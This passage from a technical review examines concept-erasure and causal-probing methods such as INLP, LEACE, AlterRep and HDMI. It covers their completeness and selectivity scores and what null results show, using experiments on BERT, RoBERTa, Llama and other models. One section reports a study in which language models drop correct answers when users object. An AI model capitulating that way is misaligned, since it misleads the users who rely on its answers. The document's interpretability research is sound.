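| Lexical relation | 80.6% → 40.2% | +0.06 | 62.7% → 26.2% | +0.11 |
| Monotonicity | 87.7% → 41.4% | −0.09 | 89.8% → 46.5% | 0 |
| Both features | 64.5% → 20.5% | +0.32 | 57.6% → 8.1% | −1.67 |
| Correct answer | 78.1% → 40.6% | −1.57 | 82.8% → 57.9% | −16.53 |

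The last row shows why we can't trust the usual reading of these amnesic tests, which is that neither model uses the lexical relation or monotonicity. The first model still got 78% of the answers right after INLP was applied to erase the correct answer. Its classifier's only input is the activation after erasure, so that activation must still have contained information about the answer.

Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too little of a highly redundant activation to have an effect. Each round removes at most three of RoBERTa-large's 1,024 dimensions when there are two or three classes. Removing a few random directions had no effect either.

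Redundancy alone can't explain the result, though. If INLP had fully succeeded, no linear copy of the answer would have remained anywhere in the activation. The classifier must therefore have used either a linear signal that INLP's probes missed or a nonlinear one. It could use a nonlinear signal because, in the standard implementation of RoBERTa, the classifier has a hidden layer with a nonlinear function. Rozanova and colleagues dismiss this possibility because they take the classifier to be linear.

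The erasures also appear to have been unreliable. The two features together determine the answer, so if erasing both gave all six pairings the same mean activation, the different answers would have the same mean too. Erasing both features should then lower performance about as much as erasing the answer. In the second model, erasing both features lowered it by 1.7 points, while erasing the answer lowered it by 16.5. The probe for the six pairings also ended at 8%, below the 17% expected from random guessing. A probe that does much worse than guessing may have learned a pattern that is reversed in the test data.

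The other three models scored only 46–57% on the task before erasure, and some of their scores rose after an erasure, by as much as 13.7 points. In the two BERT models, erasing the answer changed the probe's accuracy by less than half a point, so there was probably no linear signal to erase.

### Keeping only the probe's directions

Rozanova and colleagues proposed a variant called mnestic probing, which keeps the directions that INLP finds and deletes everything else. If $P$ is INLP's final projection and $h$ is the activation, amnesic probing gives the classifier $Ph$, and mnestic probing gives it $(I - P)h$. They added the directions one round at a time and measured the classifier's accuracy after each round.

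For the combined label and the correct answer, accuracy rose sharply after the first few directions, much faster than with random ones. It rose nearly as sharply for the lexical relation. For monotonicity, it did not clearly rise faster than with random directions, so mnestic probing may have missed a feature that the task requires.

The amnesic test checks whether the network needs part of an activation, while the mnestic test checks whether that part is enough. Suppose an activation holds a value $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the network answers according to the sign of the sum. Deleting the first number leaves a sum of $y$, which has the same sign, so the amnesic test finds no effect. Keeping only the first number also preserves the answer, so the mnestic test finds that this number is enough. The network uses both copies but needs only one of them.

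Mnestic results also need to be compared with results from many random sets of directions. Adding enough directions of any kind restores the original accuracy, and in these experiments as few as three random directions were sometimes enough to match the full model.

### A concept the task requires

INLP can produce a clear effect when the test targets the right place. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gave BERT sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" with the verb hidden. An answer counted as correct if BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go", which requires identifying the subject as singular.

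They erased grammatical number from one layer at a time, at the position of either the subject noun or the hidden verb. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost. Layer 0 is the input embedding.

| Layer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased from the noun | 32 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased from the hidden verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

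Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most one point at any layer above the embedding, so the large drops are good evidence that BERT uses grammatical number. But half of the drops in the table are close to zero. A researcher who tested only the noun at layer 10, or only the verb at layer 6, would have concluded that BERT doesn't use number.

Erasing number from the noun at layer 10 worked, lowering a probe's accuracy by 37 points. It had no effect on the answer because the information had already spread to the rest of the sentence. Lasri and colleagues confirmed this by blocking attention between positions. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they blocked attention from the verb to the subject, but by up to 40 when they blocked attention from every position to the subject. Much of the information about number therefore reaches the verb through other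 words.

### A nonlinear residue

Nonlinear probes can often still detect a concept after linear erasure, as Saillenfest and Lemberger found with LEACE. A network that performs as well as before might therefore be using the information that remains.

One way to check whether the network used the concept is to repeat the test with an eraser that also defeats strong nonlinear probes. These erasers destroy a lot of other information, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret, but this matters less when performance stays the same. If a network does equally well after losing both the concept and hundreds of other directions, it could do without all of them at that layer. A destructive method such as INLP can provide stronger evidence than LEACE that the network did not use the concept, provided that it removes the concept.

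The exception is when losing the concept breaks some answers and the other damage from the erasure happens to fix about as many, so average accuracy stays the same. The large gains in some of Rozanova and colleagues' models show that an erasure can improve accuracy. It is therefore worth reporting how many individual answers changed, as well as the average.

### Recovery in later layers

In one astronomy model, the concept came back almost at once. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examines how a transformer called AION-1 estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, from images and brightness measurements.

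They first changed the input to show that the model uses a galaxy's spatial extent. Replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness reduced the $R^2$ of the redshift estimates (the share of the variation in redshift that they explain) from 0.931 to 0.556. The estimates worsened most for the most extended galaxies, as we would expect if the model was using extent.

Zhang and colleagues then used LEACE to erase extent from the output of the first of twelve blocks. A linear probe's $R^2$ for extent fell from 0.903 to zero. After the attention step of the next block, $R^2$ was 0.909, almost the same as in the unedited model. The eraser had been fitted to the average over all positions in the input. Attention takes weighted averages, so a different weighting may have brought the information back.

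The erasure still lowered the $R^2$ of a redshift probe at the end of the network by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. The recovered information therefore did not fully replace what was erased, even though the probe for extent had almost fully recovered.

A researcher can test whether later layers recover the concept by training new probes at each one. If the probes succeed, the concept has to be erased at those layers too before unchanged performance is much evidence about whether the network as a whole used it. Later components can also compensate for other kinds of damage, which *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls self-repair.

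### A redundant copy

A network can also hold a second copy of the concept that the intervention does not change. Zhang and colleagues found that one attention head in AION-1's first block predicted spatial extent better than any other ($R^2 = 0.767$). Setting that head's output to zero changed the $R^2$ of the redshift estimates by less than 0.002, because the other eleven heads also carried information about extent, which a probe could read from them equally well ($R^2 = 0.771$).

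Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found redundancy within single activations in BERT. They estimated that the first half of an activation carried 2.2 nats (a unit of information) about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, the second half 2.6, and the whole only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves.

If activations contain more than one copy of a concept, a probe may rely on one copy while the network relies on another. Tucker and colleagues therefore hid a random part of each activation while training the probe, to force it to learn every copy. To test whether the network used syntax, they edited its activations until the probe predicted a different grammatical structure. With these probes, they found signs that a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions used syntax, which tests with earlier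 probes had not found.

This problem is most serious for methods that edit only what one probe uses. LEACE and mean projection delete every linear copy within the activations they are fitted on, so a refit linear probe is enough to check for copies there. Neither method removes copies at other positions or layers, but a researcher can test for those by erasing the concept at several positions at once. Intervening in only one place can miss an effect. Lasri and colleagues found almost no effect from blocking attention in any single layer of BERT, but a large effect from blocking it in layers 2 to 8 together.

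### A probe that found something else

A probe can also predict a concept from a feature that is only correlated with it. Erasing that feature may leave performance unchanged even if the network uses the concept in another form.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct treats a statement as true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, to compare the features the probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

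An eraser can remove the wrong directions even when the concept is labelled correctly. Lasri and colleagues found that trying to erase the subject's number using directions learned from verbs did not hurt BERT's accuracy. BERT encodes grammatical number along different directions for nouns and verbs, so the eraser has to be fitted on the same kind of token that the test will edit.

If a researcher suspects that a probe relies on a correlate, they can collect examples in which the correlate does not predict the concept. For part of speech and topic, these would include equal numbers of nouns and verbs for each topic. If a probe trained on these examples can still predict the concept from the erased activations, the original erasure did not remove it.

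### A measure that misses the change

Accuracy changes only if the network's answers change. In the example with two copies of $y$, deleting one copy halves the sum but does not change its sign. The network's confidence may fall sharply while its accuracy stays at 100%.

Whether performance looks unchanged can also depend on the unit being scored. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines networks that solve puzzles such as mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states. Disabling one state at every step barely changed how many tokens the model got right, but reduced its rate of valid paths through the maze by 32.5%. A single wrong step can ruin a path, so if a path has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, only about 74% of paths will be fully correct.

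Performance can also stay unchanged because the task is too easy. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses LEACE to erase three concepts from BERT and checks the effects on several tasks. Accuracy on one check, on negation, did not drop as expected, which the paper attributes to a starting accuracy of 96.3% that left "no room to detect a drop". But accuracy that high has plenty of room to fall, so the more likely problem is that the model gave the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong one on most questions. Measuring the difference in log-probability between the two answers would show whether the erasure narrowed that gap.

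### The phrase boundaries in BERT

When Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, accuracy rose slightly on visible words and fell slightly on hidden ones.

| | Phrase start | Phrase end |
|---|---|---|
| Visible words, no erasure | 94.00% | 94.00% |
| Visible words, INLP | 94.21% | 94.32% |
| Visible words, random directions | 93.75% | 93.86% |
| Hidden words, no erasure | 57.71% | 57.71% |
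| Hidden words, INLP | 56.89% | 56.19% |
| Hidden words, random directions | 57.46% | 57.27% |

For visible words, before erasure, a probe predicted phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy and phrase ends with 83.1%, against majority rates of about 59%. INLP removed 36 directions for phrase starts and 22 for phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues conclude that these properties are not important for word prediction at this point in the network, and even slightly harm it.

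Several of the alternative explanations don't apply to this result. The word-prediction layer comes directly after the erasure and uses only the activation at one position, so no later block can rebuild the concept and the layer can't use a copy at another position. The measure also wasn't too coarse, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence covers the probabilities of all possible words. It was 0.01 after both erasures and after random removal.

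A nonlinear residue is harder to rule out, because a softmax over thousands of words can use one. BERT may also track phrases in a way that differs from the grammarians' labels. Still, the result is fairly good evidence for the narrow claim that the last step of reproducing a visible word makes little use of linearly encoded phrase boundaries.

We can infer little from that claim about whether BERT uses phrase boundaries in general, since copying a visible word doesn't require any grammar. When the words were hidden, erasure lowered performance by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The divergence was also about three times that of the random control. These effects are small, but they suggest that BERT uses something in the phrase-boundary directions when it has to work out a word from its context.

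Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. Their tests at individual layers partly support this. When words were hidden, erasure did the most harm at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and at layer 6 for phrase ends, although the effect for phrase starts was modest. Erasing the boundaries at some layers improved accuracy when the words were visible.

### What makes a null convincing

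Unchanged performance is convincing evidence only if the experiment also has a positive control, meaning a concept that the network is known to use for the task. Erasing that concept with the same method, at the same layer and position, should visibly lower performance. Grammatical number is a good control for verb agreement because BERT can't solve that task without it. In Rozanova and colleagues' experiment, the correct answer served as the positive control. The clearest sign that something was wrong was that erasing it from the first model did not produce the expected drop.

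After erasure, a strong probe must also be unable to recover the concept, both where the erasure happens and at later layers. If the claim is about the whole network, the test has to cover all the layers and positions where the concept could be.

Finally, the confidence interval must rule out any change in performance large enough to matter. Suppose an erasure switches 10% of the network's answers between right and wrong, with about as many gains as losses. With 80 independent questions, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is about 7 points either way. Narrowing it to 1 point either way takes about 3,800 questions. The small gains from erasing phrase boundaries in BERT could therefore be chance, depending on how many predictions changed.

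An experiment on larger language models shows how much the interval matters. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied whether models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They took the difference between a model's mean activations when it gave in and when it held firm, then projected this direction out at every layer. The gate in the table is a probe AUROC of at least 0.70, a threshold they set in advance.

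| Model | Passed the gate | Change in wrong reversals, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes, 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes, 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction affects behaviour only where the probe is strong. The Llama result gives this some support, because its interval excludes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The smallest model's interval includes an effect of that size, so its null result can't show that the two Qwen models differ.

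The positive control was a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. The probe scored a perfect 1.000 on it in all eight models. This shows that the method can find a direction, but not that removing one would change behaviour. The drop in Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence that removal can change behaviour, though it comes from a different model than Llama. The direction in Llama separates the two outcomes only moderately well, so Llama may use other information that the projection left in place.

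Some experiments check that the intervention has an effect in the same model that produces the null result. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) projects out a direction in Qwen3-4B that tracks whether an announced event is good or bad. This changed 8.2% of the model's actions (interval 6.0 to 11.0%), compared with about 0.5% for a random direction. But the difference between the model's behaviour after good and bad announcements fell only from 0.313 to 0.303. A failed intervention can't explain this null result, because the edit did change the model's actions. Most of the difference must therefore reach the model's actions by some route other than that direction, and that route could still carry information about whether the event is good or bad.

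## Can completeness and selectivity be measured, and is changing a concept's value a better test than deleting it?

Whether an amnesic test means anything depends on how complete and selective the erasure was. Canby and colleagues propose scoring both from 0 to 1. INLP and R-LACE got low completeness scores on BERT, while a method that changes a concept's value instead of deleting it got a perfect one. They conclude that deletion itself is the problem, but their score could produce the same result even if the deletion worked.

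### The formulas

Canby and colleagues compute the scores with validation probes, which they train on different data from the probes that guide the edit. Given an activation, a validation probe outputs a probability for each value of a concept. Canby and colleagues treat these probabilities as a measure of what the activation encodes, and they never retrain the validation probes on edited activations.

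They compare two sets of probabilities by their total variation distance $\delta$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the edit is supposed to change the concept to a new value, the goal $P^*$ is a probability of 1 for that value. Completeness is

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*),$$

where $\hat P$ is the validation probe's output after the edit. If the edit is supposed to delete a concept with $k$ values, the goal is a probability of $1/k$ for each, and completeness is

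$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, P^*).$$

The extra factor makes the lowest possible score 0. Selectivity compares a second validation probe's output for some other concept before the edit ($P$) and after it ($\hat P$):

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P, P)}{m}, \qquad m = \max(1 - \min P,\ \max P).$$

Dividing by $m$, the largest change possible from that starting point, again makes the lowest score 0. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the average completeness $C$ and the average selectivity $S$:

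$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness is close to 0 if the probe was confident before the edit, so its reliability is also close to 0.

Suppose the concept is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the subject is "boy". After a deletion, the validation probe still assigns "singular" a probability of 0.9. This is 0.4 away from an even split, so completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The same edit lowers the probability that a different noun in the sentence is singular from 0.8 to 0.6. The distance is 0.2 and $m$ is 0.8, so selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$ and reliability is 0.32. If a swap led the probe to assign "plural" a probability of 0.9, with the same side effect, completeness would be 0.9 and reliability would be 0.82.

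### Subject-verb agreement in BERT

Like Lasri and colleagues, Canby and colleagues had BERT choose the right form of a hidden verb. They used sentences from Wikipedia, such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", and BERT was right for 98.62% of them. The target concept was the subject's grammatical number. The other concept, which should not affect the verb, was the number of a non-subject noun just before the verb, such as "keys".

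They used 40% of the data to train the validation probes, 40% to train the probes used for the edits, and 20% for testing. For the validation probes, they chose a subset in which the two concepts were independent, so that neither probe could rely on the other concept. They left the association between the concepts in the data for the edits, because researchers can't always remove it in practice. The association was mild. In the test set, the nearby noun was singular for about 86% of singular subjects and 71% of plural ones.

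They compared INLP and R-LACE with four methods that swap the value:

- AlterRep starts from INLP's classifiers. After INLP's projection, it adds a part along their weight vectors that lies on the side of the opposite value.
- FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack come from research on fooling image classifiers. Each uses a small neural network trained to predict the concept, and changes the activation until the network predicts the opposite value. No number in the activation may change by more than a set amount.

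If $h_0$ is the activation after INLP and the $w_i$ are the classifiers' weight vectors, AlterRep's edit is

$$h' = h_0 \pm \alpha \sum_i |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i.$$

The sign determines which value the activation moves towards, and $\alpha$ determines how far. (The paper's appendix prints $h$ for the final $w_i$, which must be a misprint, since the push has to go along the classifier's direction.)

Every method has a setting that controls the strength of the edit, such as the number of directions INLP removes. Stronger edits were generally more complete and less selective. The table shows each method's results in BERT's last layer at the setting that gave the highest reliability.

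| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | linear deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | linear deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE, mean projection or SAL.

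The reliability column can be misleading because completeness and selectivity matter for different conclusions. PGD and INLP have similar reliability, but INLP is more selective, so it is the safer choice for interpreting a drop in performance. PGD would be safer for interpreting no change, because its erasure is more complete.

The selectivity scores cover only one other concept, so an edit could damage tense or topic without affecting them. The probe for that concept was also fairly weak. It was right 88.4% of the time, but always guessing "singular" would be right for about 81.5% of these nouns in the test set. A probe that mostly outputs the more common value can miss real damage, so the true selectivity may be lower. The probe for the subject's number was right 99.4% of the time.

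FGSM probably has low selectivity because it moves every value in the activation by the full amount allowed, however little that value matters to the probe. At its best setting, it moved each of the 768 values in BERT's activation by 0.112, a total distance of about 3.1. Much of that movement probably has nothing to do with whether the subject is singular or plural.

### Earlier layers and other models

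The nonlinear swaps were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 of BERT, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD had the highest reliability overall, at layer 4. INLP and R-LACE were the least reliable at almost every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode grammatical number nonlinearly in its earlier layers and more linearly near the output, where a linear layer has to extract it.

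That is plausible, but nonlinear swaps also have an advantage in this comparison. An edit designed to fool one neural network often fools another trained on the same task, even when a person would see no relevant change. The validation probes were neural networks trained on the same kind of activations as the networks that guided the swaps. A high completeness score might therefore mean that the edit fooled both probes without changing the information BERT's later layers use. Linear validation probes ranked the methods in the same order at each layer. This is some reassurance, but such edits can fool linear classifiers too.

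The version published in December 2025 added GPT-2 and three Pythia models. It concludes that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable than linear interventions", with BERT's last layer as an exception.

### Do higher scores go with larger effects?

If the scores measure what they should, a more complete edit of the subject's number should lower BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb more. Canby and colleagues tested this in the last layer and found that higher reliability generally went with a larger loss of accuracy, mainly because of completeness. AlterRep lowered accuracy to nearly zero at most settings. The nonlinear swaps could lower it as much, but only at settings stronger than those that maximised their reliability.

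Part of this relationship would appear even if both kinds of edit worked perfectly, because swaps would still reduce accuracy more than deletions. A perfect swap should make BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time, while a perfect deletion should leave it guessing, which would still be right half of the time, or about 70% of the time if it always chose the singular.

Comparing different settings of one method avoids this problem. With INLP, more reliable settings reduced accuracy more, as the scores would predict. With R-LACE, accuracy fell by about the same amount across settings with quite different completeness, so for that method the score was a poor predictor of how much accuracy BERT lost.

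### Is deletion at fault, or the score?

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, but INLP's completeness was 0.33 and AlterRep's was 1.00. The classifiers evidently found directions that the validation probe responds to, so Canby and colleagues look for the explanation in deletion itself. Swapping the number of "boy" gives "boys", and BERT often produces activations for "boys". But every English noun in a sentence is singular or plural, so an activation without number doesn't correspond to any sentence. They note that the validation probe was never trained on such activations and may handle them badly. They consider this a problem with deletion in general, not with any particular method.

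But if the probe handles these activations badly, its output is poor evidence that the concept survived. The formula for deletion never uses the true label. For a concept with two values, completeness is twice the probability of the less likely value, whether or not that value is correct. INLP's score of 0.33 means that the probe gave the value it favored a probability of about 0.83 on average. If that value was usually correct, most of the information survived. But a probe that answered "singular" with 83% confidence for every sentence would produce the same score, even though its answers contained no information about the subject.

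Measured completeness can be low even when deletion is perfect. Suppose an activation has a single number $x$ for the concept, $+1$ for singular and $-1$ for plural, and the validation probe computes the probability of "singular" by applying a sigmoid to $10(x + 0.3)$. The probe classifies all the original activations correctly with more than 99% confidence. A perfect deletion sets $x$ to 0 for every word, so the sigmoid's input is always 3 and the probe always gives "singular" a probability of 95%. Completeness is then only 0.09. The probe had no training examples near 0, so its training did not require it to be uncertain there.

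Requiring an even split is also questionable. Canby and colleagues argue that a network that doesn't encode a value shouldn't favour either one, and that a frozen probe can't learn the base rates of erased activations. But the probe may have already learned the base rates of the original activations. In the test set, 69.8% of subjects were singular. If the validation probe predicted singular with that probability whenever the activations contained no evidence either way, a perfect deletion would have a completeness of only 0.60.

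The completeness score can also be too high. In the first section's example, the original probe scored every erased word at zero, although a new probe could still separate nouns from verbs. A validation probe that had learned the same direction as the original would output 50% for every word, so completeness would be 1.00.

Refitting the validation probe on the erased activations, and scoring it on new ones, would settle much of this. Its loss should then be compared with the loss from predicting the base rates, not an even split. The two probes together allow a more precise reading:

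| Fixed probe after deletion | Refit probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | No better than the base rates | The concept is gone, and the fixed probe is misreading unfamiliar activations |
| Confident and usually right | Recovers the concept | The concept survived in a form that the fixed probe can read |
| Uncertain | Recovers the concept | The concept survived, but not in a form that the fixed probe reads |
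| Uncertain | No better than the base rates | The concept is gone, as far as this type of probe can detect |

An easier check is to report the fixed probe's accuracy as well as its confidence. If it is highly confident but no more accurate than guessing from the base rates, the low completeness score isn't evidence that the probe can still detect the concept.

Information that survived erasure may well explain some of INLP's low score. Its best setting removed only eight directions, and in the biographies INLP had to remove far more than one to hide gender from a linear probe. R-LACE's result is harder to explain that way. Removing one direction is enough to hide a yes-or-no concept from linear probes, but R-LACE was most reliable when it removed 33, and its scores rose and fell as the number increased. The validation probes were nonlinear, so they may have detected nonlinear traces of the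 concept, or they may have responded unpredictably to unfamiliar activations. With linear validation probes, both methods had higher completeness and lower selectivity.

Tests that delete part of a model's input have the same difficulty. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes how a drop after such a deletion reflects both the importance of what was deleted and the difference between damaged inputs and the model's training data. It also describes an earlier method, ROAR, that retrains the model to separate the two effects. Retraining the probe separates them for a measure of completeness, but not for the amnesic test, because the later layers have to stay frozen. If erased activations differ from those a probe was trained on, they may also differ from those the later layers were trained on, which could explain part of a drop in performance. On this point,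 Canby and colleagues' worry about deletion is justified, even if their score is not good evidence for it.

How serious the worry is depends on the concept, because some concepts can be absent in ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies how models keep track of which objects are in which boxes after someone puts objects in or takes them out. Probes found a "remove tag", a signal in the activations that an object has been taken out. Projecting it out of the object's activation led the models to predict the removed object again. Ordinary text includes objects that no one has removed, so deleting the tag corresponds to a situation that occurs naturally. The test also measured selectivity by behaviour, checking that the models still predicted the other objects in the box. Projecting the tag out at the word for the box did not have the intended effect.

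Changing a concept's value doesn't always produce something natural. "Boy" has a plural, but there is no obvious sentence in which "of" is a verb. When a concept has many values, the researcher also has to choose a new one. Canby and colleagues average completeness over all the alternatives.

### What a swap can show

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues introduced AlterRep in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021). They used sentence openings like "The skater the officers love", followed by a hidden verb. The verb should be singular to agree with "skater", but a model that treated it as part of the clause about the officers would make it plural. If the model uses its representation of clauses in line with English grammar, pushing the activation towards "inside the clause" should make plural verbs more likely, and pushing it the other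 way should make them less likely.

The main advantage of changing a concept's value over deleting it is that researchers can predict which answer will replace the old one, and general damage is unlikely to produce that particular answer consistently. With deletion, they can predict only that performance will get worse, which many kinds of damage can cause.

But a swap shows that the network responds to certain directions, not that it needs them. In the earlier example, the activation holds a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the network's answer depends on the sign of the sum. Deleting the first number doesn't change the answer, but changing that number from $y$ to $-3y$ reverses it. Both tests are correct, since the network is sensitive to the first number but can do without it.

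The same example shows why a completeness of 1.00 is weaker evidence of removal for a swap than for a deletion. A validation probe that reads the sum would predict the new value with high confidence even though the second number still holds the old one, because the push outweighs the original information without removing it. To check for this, a researcher could push every activation towards the same value, say singular, and then train a new probe to predict the original values. If the new probe succeeds, the original information is still there.

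Changing a concept's value with a large edit can also trigger responses that never occur in normal use. Suppose a number in the activation normally lies between $-1$ and $1$, and a later unit switches on only when that number exceeds 2. The unit normally has no effect, but an edit that moves the number to 3 would switch it on and could change the output. The edit should therefore be no larger than the natural difference between the concept's two values.

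Correlated concepts are at least as much of a problem for swaps as for deletion. In the earlier example, 80% of nouns come from texts about sport and 80% of verbs from texts about finance. INLP's first classifier used the part-of-speech number, and its second used the topic number. With both classifiers and $\alpha = 1$, AlterRep turns a sport noun at $(1, 0.5)$ into $(-1, -0.5)$, the activation of a finance verb.

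| Word | Share of words | Before | After AlterRep | Topic, from the sign of the second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, sport | 40% | (1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | changes to finance |
| Noun, finance | 10% | (1, −0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | stays finance |
| Verb, sport | 10% | (−1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | stays sport |
| Verb, finance | 40% | (−1, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) | changes to sport |

A network that uses only the sign of the topic number would change its answer for 80% of words, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that it relies heavily on part of speech. LEACE left all four signs unchanged, so it would not have misled the researcher about this network. A researcher who had labelled the topics would catch the error with a validation probe for topic, because selectivity would be only 0.2 if the probe was certain of every topic. The association in BERT's agreement data was much weaker than in this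 example, so AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 may not hold for concepts that are more closely linked.

Swaps therefore need controls too. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) edits networks that predict how an environment will develop, and compares each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. It also requires the edit to produce the intended sequence of later states, not just a change in an immediate readout. For part of speech, if the test is whether pushing a verb towards "noun" increases noun-like predictions, a wrong-target control could push it towards "adjective" instead. If that also increased noun-like predictions, the effect would not be specific to nouns.

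### Swaps in larger language models

AlterRep's high reliability in BERT did not fully carry over to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) tested swaps on both models in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. They used Canby and colleagues' scores to compare AlterRep, FGSM and PGD with a new method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), but did not include any deletion methods.

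HDMI needs no probe to make the edit. To change a singular subject to plural, it moves the activation so that the model's score for a plural verb such as "are" rises and its score for "is" falls. In the last layer, each score is a weighted sum of the activation, with weights $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$, so every step goes in the same direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha K\,(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}),$$

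where $\alpha$ is the step size and $K$ the number of steps. They used 30 steps of size 1. These are the results for the same kind of agreement sentences as in the BERT experiment:

| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
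| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

(The appendix gives different figures for PGD on Pythia, but they are identical to the ones for Llama, so this is probably a copying error.)

HDMI was the most reliable method on both models. When Khorasani and colleagues raised the new verb's score without also lowering the old verb's, completeness on Llama fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while selectivity hardly changed. AlterRep remained almost perfectly complete, but on Pythia it disturbed the grammatical number of the other noun so much that its selectivity fell to 0.32.

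Another comparison used CausalGym, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical property. HDMI did best or tied for best on most tasks, but clearly worse on others. On one task about questions and their missing subjects, its reliability on Llama was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM and 0.95 for PGD.

Many of the CausalGym selectivity scores are exactly 1.00 for every method. These scores measure whether an edit damages another concept, in this case the type of preposition near the verb. If nearly all of a task's sentences have the same type, or no preposition at all, a probe can give the same answer whatever the edit does, and selectivity will look perfect. That seems more likely than four quite different edits all causing no damage.

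AlterRep's completeness on Pythia was exactly 0.50 in several tasks. A probe that output the same value after every edit would produce this score, because each sentence pair requires one swap in each direction and half of the swaps would appear to succeed. Khorasani and colleagues report that the probes used to make the edits were at first only about 70% accurate on some Pythia tasks, and that these probes needed more training data. Like a deletion, a swap can therefore fail because the probe guiding it has not found the right directions.

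HDMI avoids that dependence, but this makes it unsuitable for testing whether a model uses a concept. Its edit is designed to make the model more likely to output "are" than "is". In the last layer, a large enough step will always do so, even in a model that has no representation of grammatical number, so the change in output would not show that the model uses number. Khorasani and colleagues don't make that inference, and they evaluate HDMI only with validation probes. Their result shows that moving an activation towards a plural verb also moves it towards what a probe classifies as a plural subject. This suggests that the two directions overlap in the last layer, but a probe could learn that overlap from the model's preparation to output the verb, whatever information the model used to choose it.
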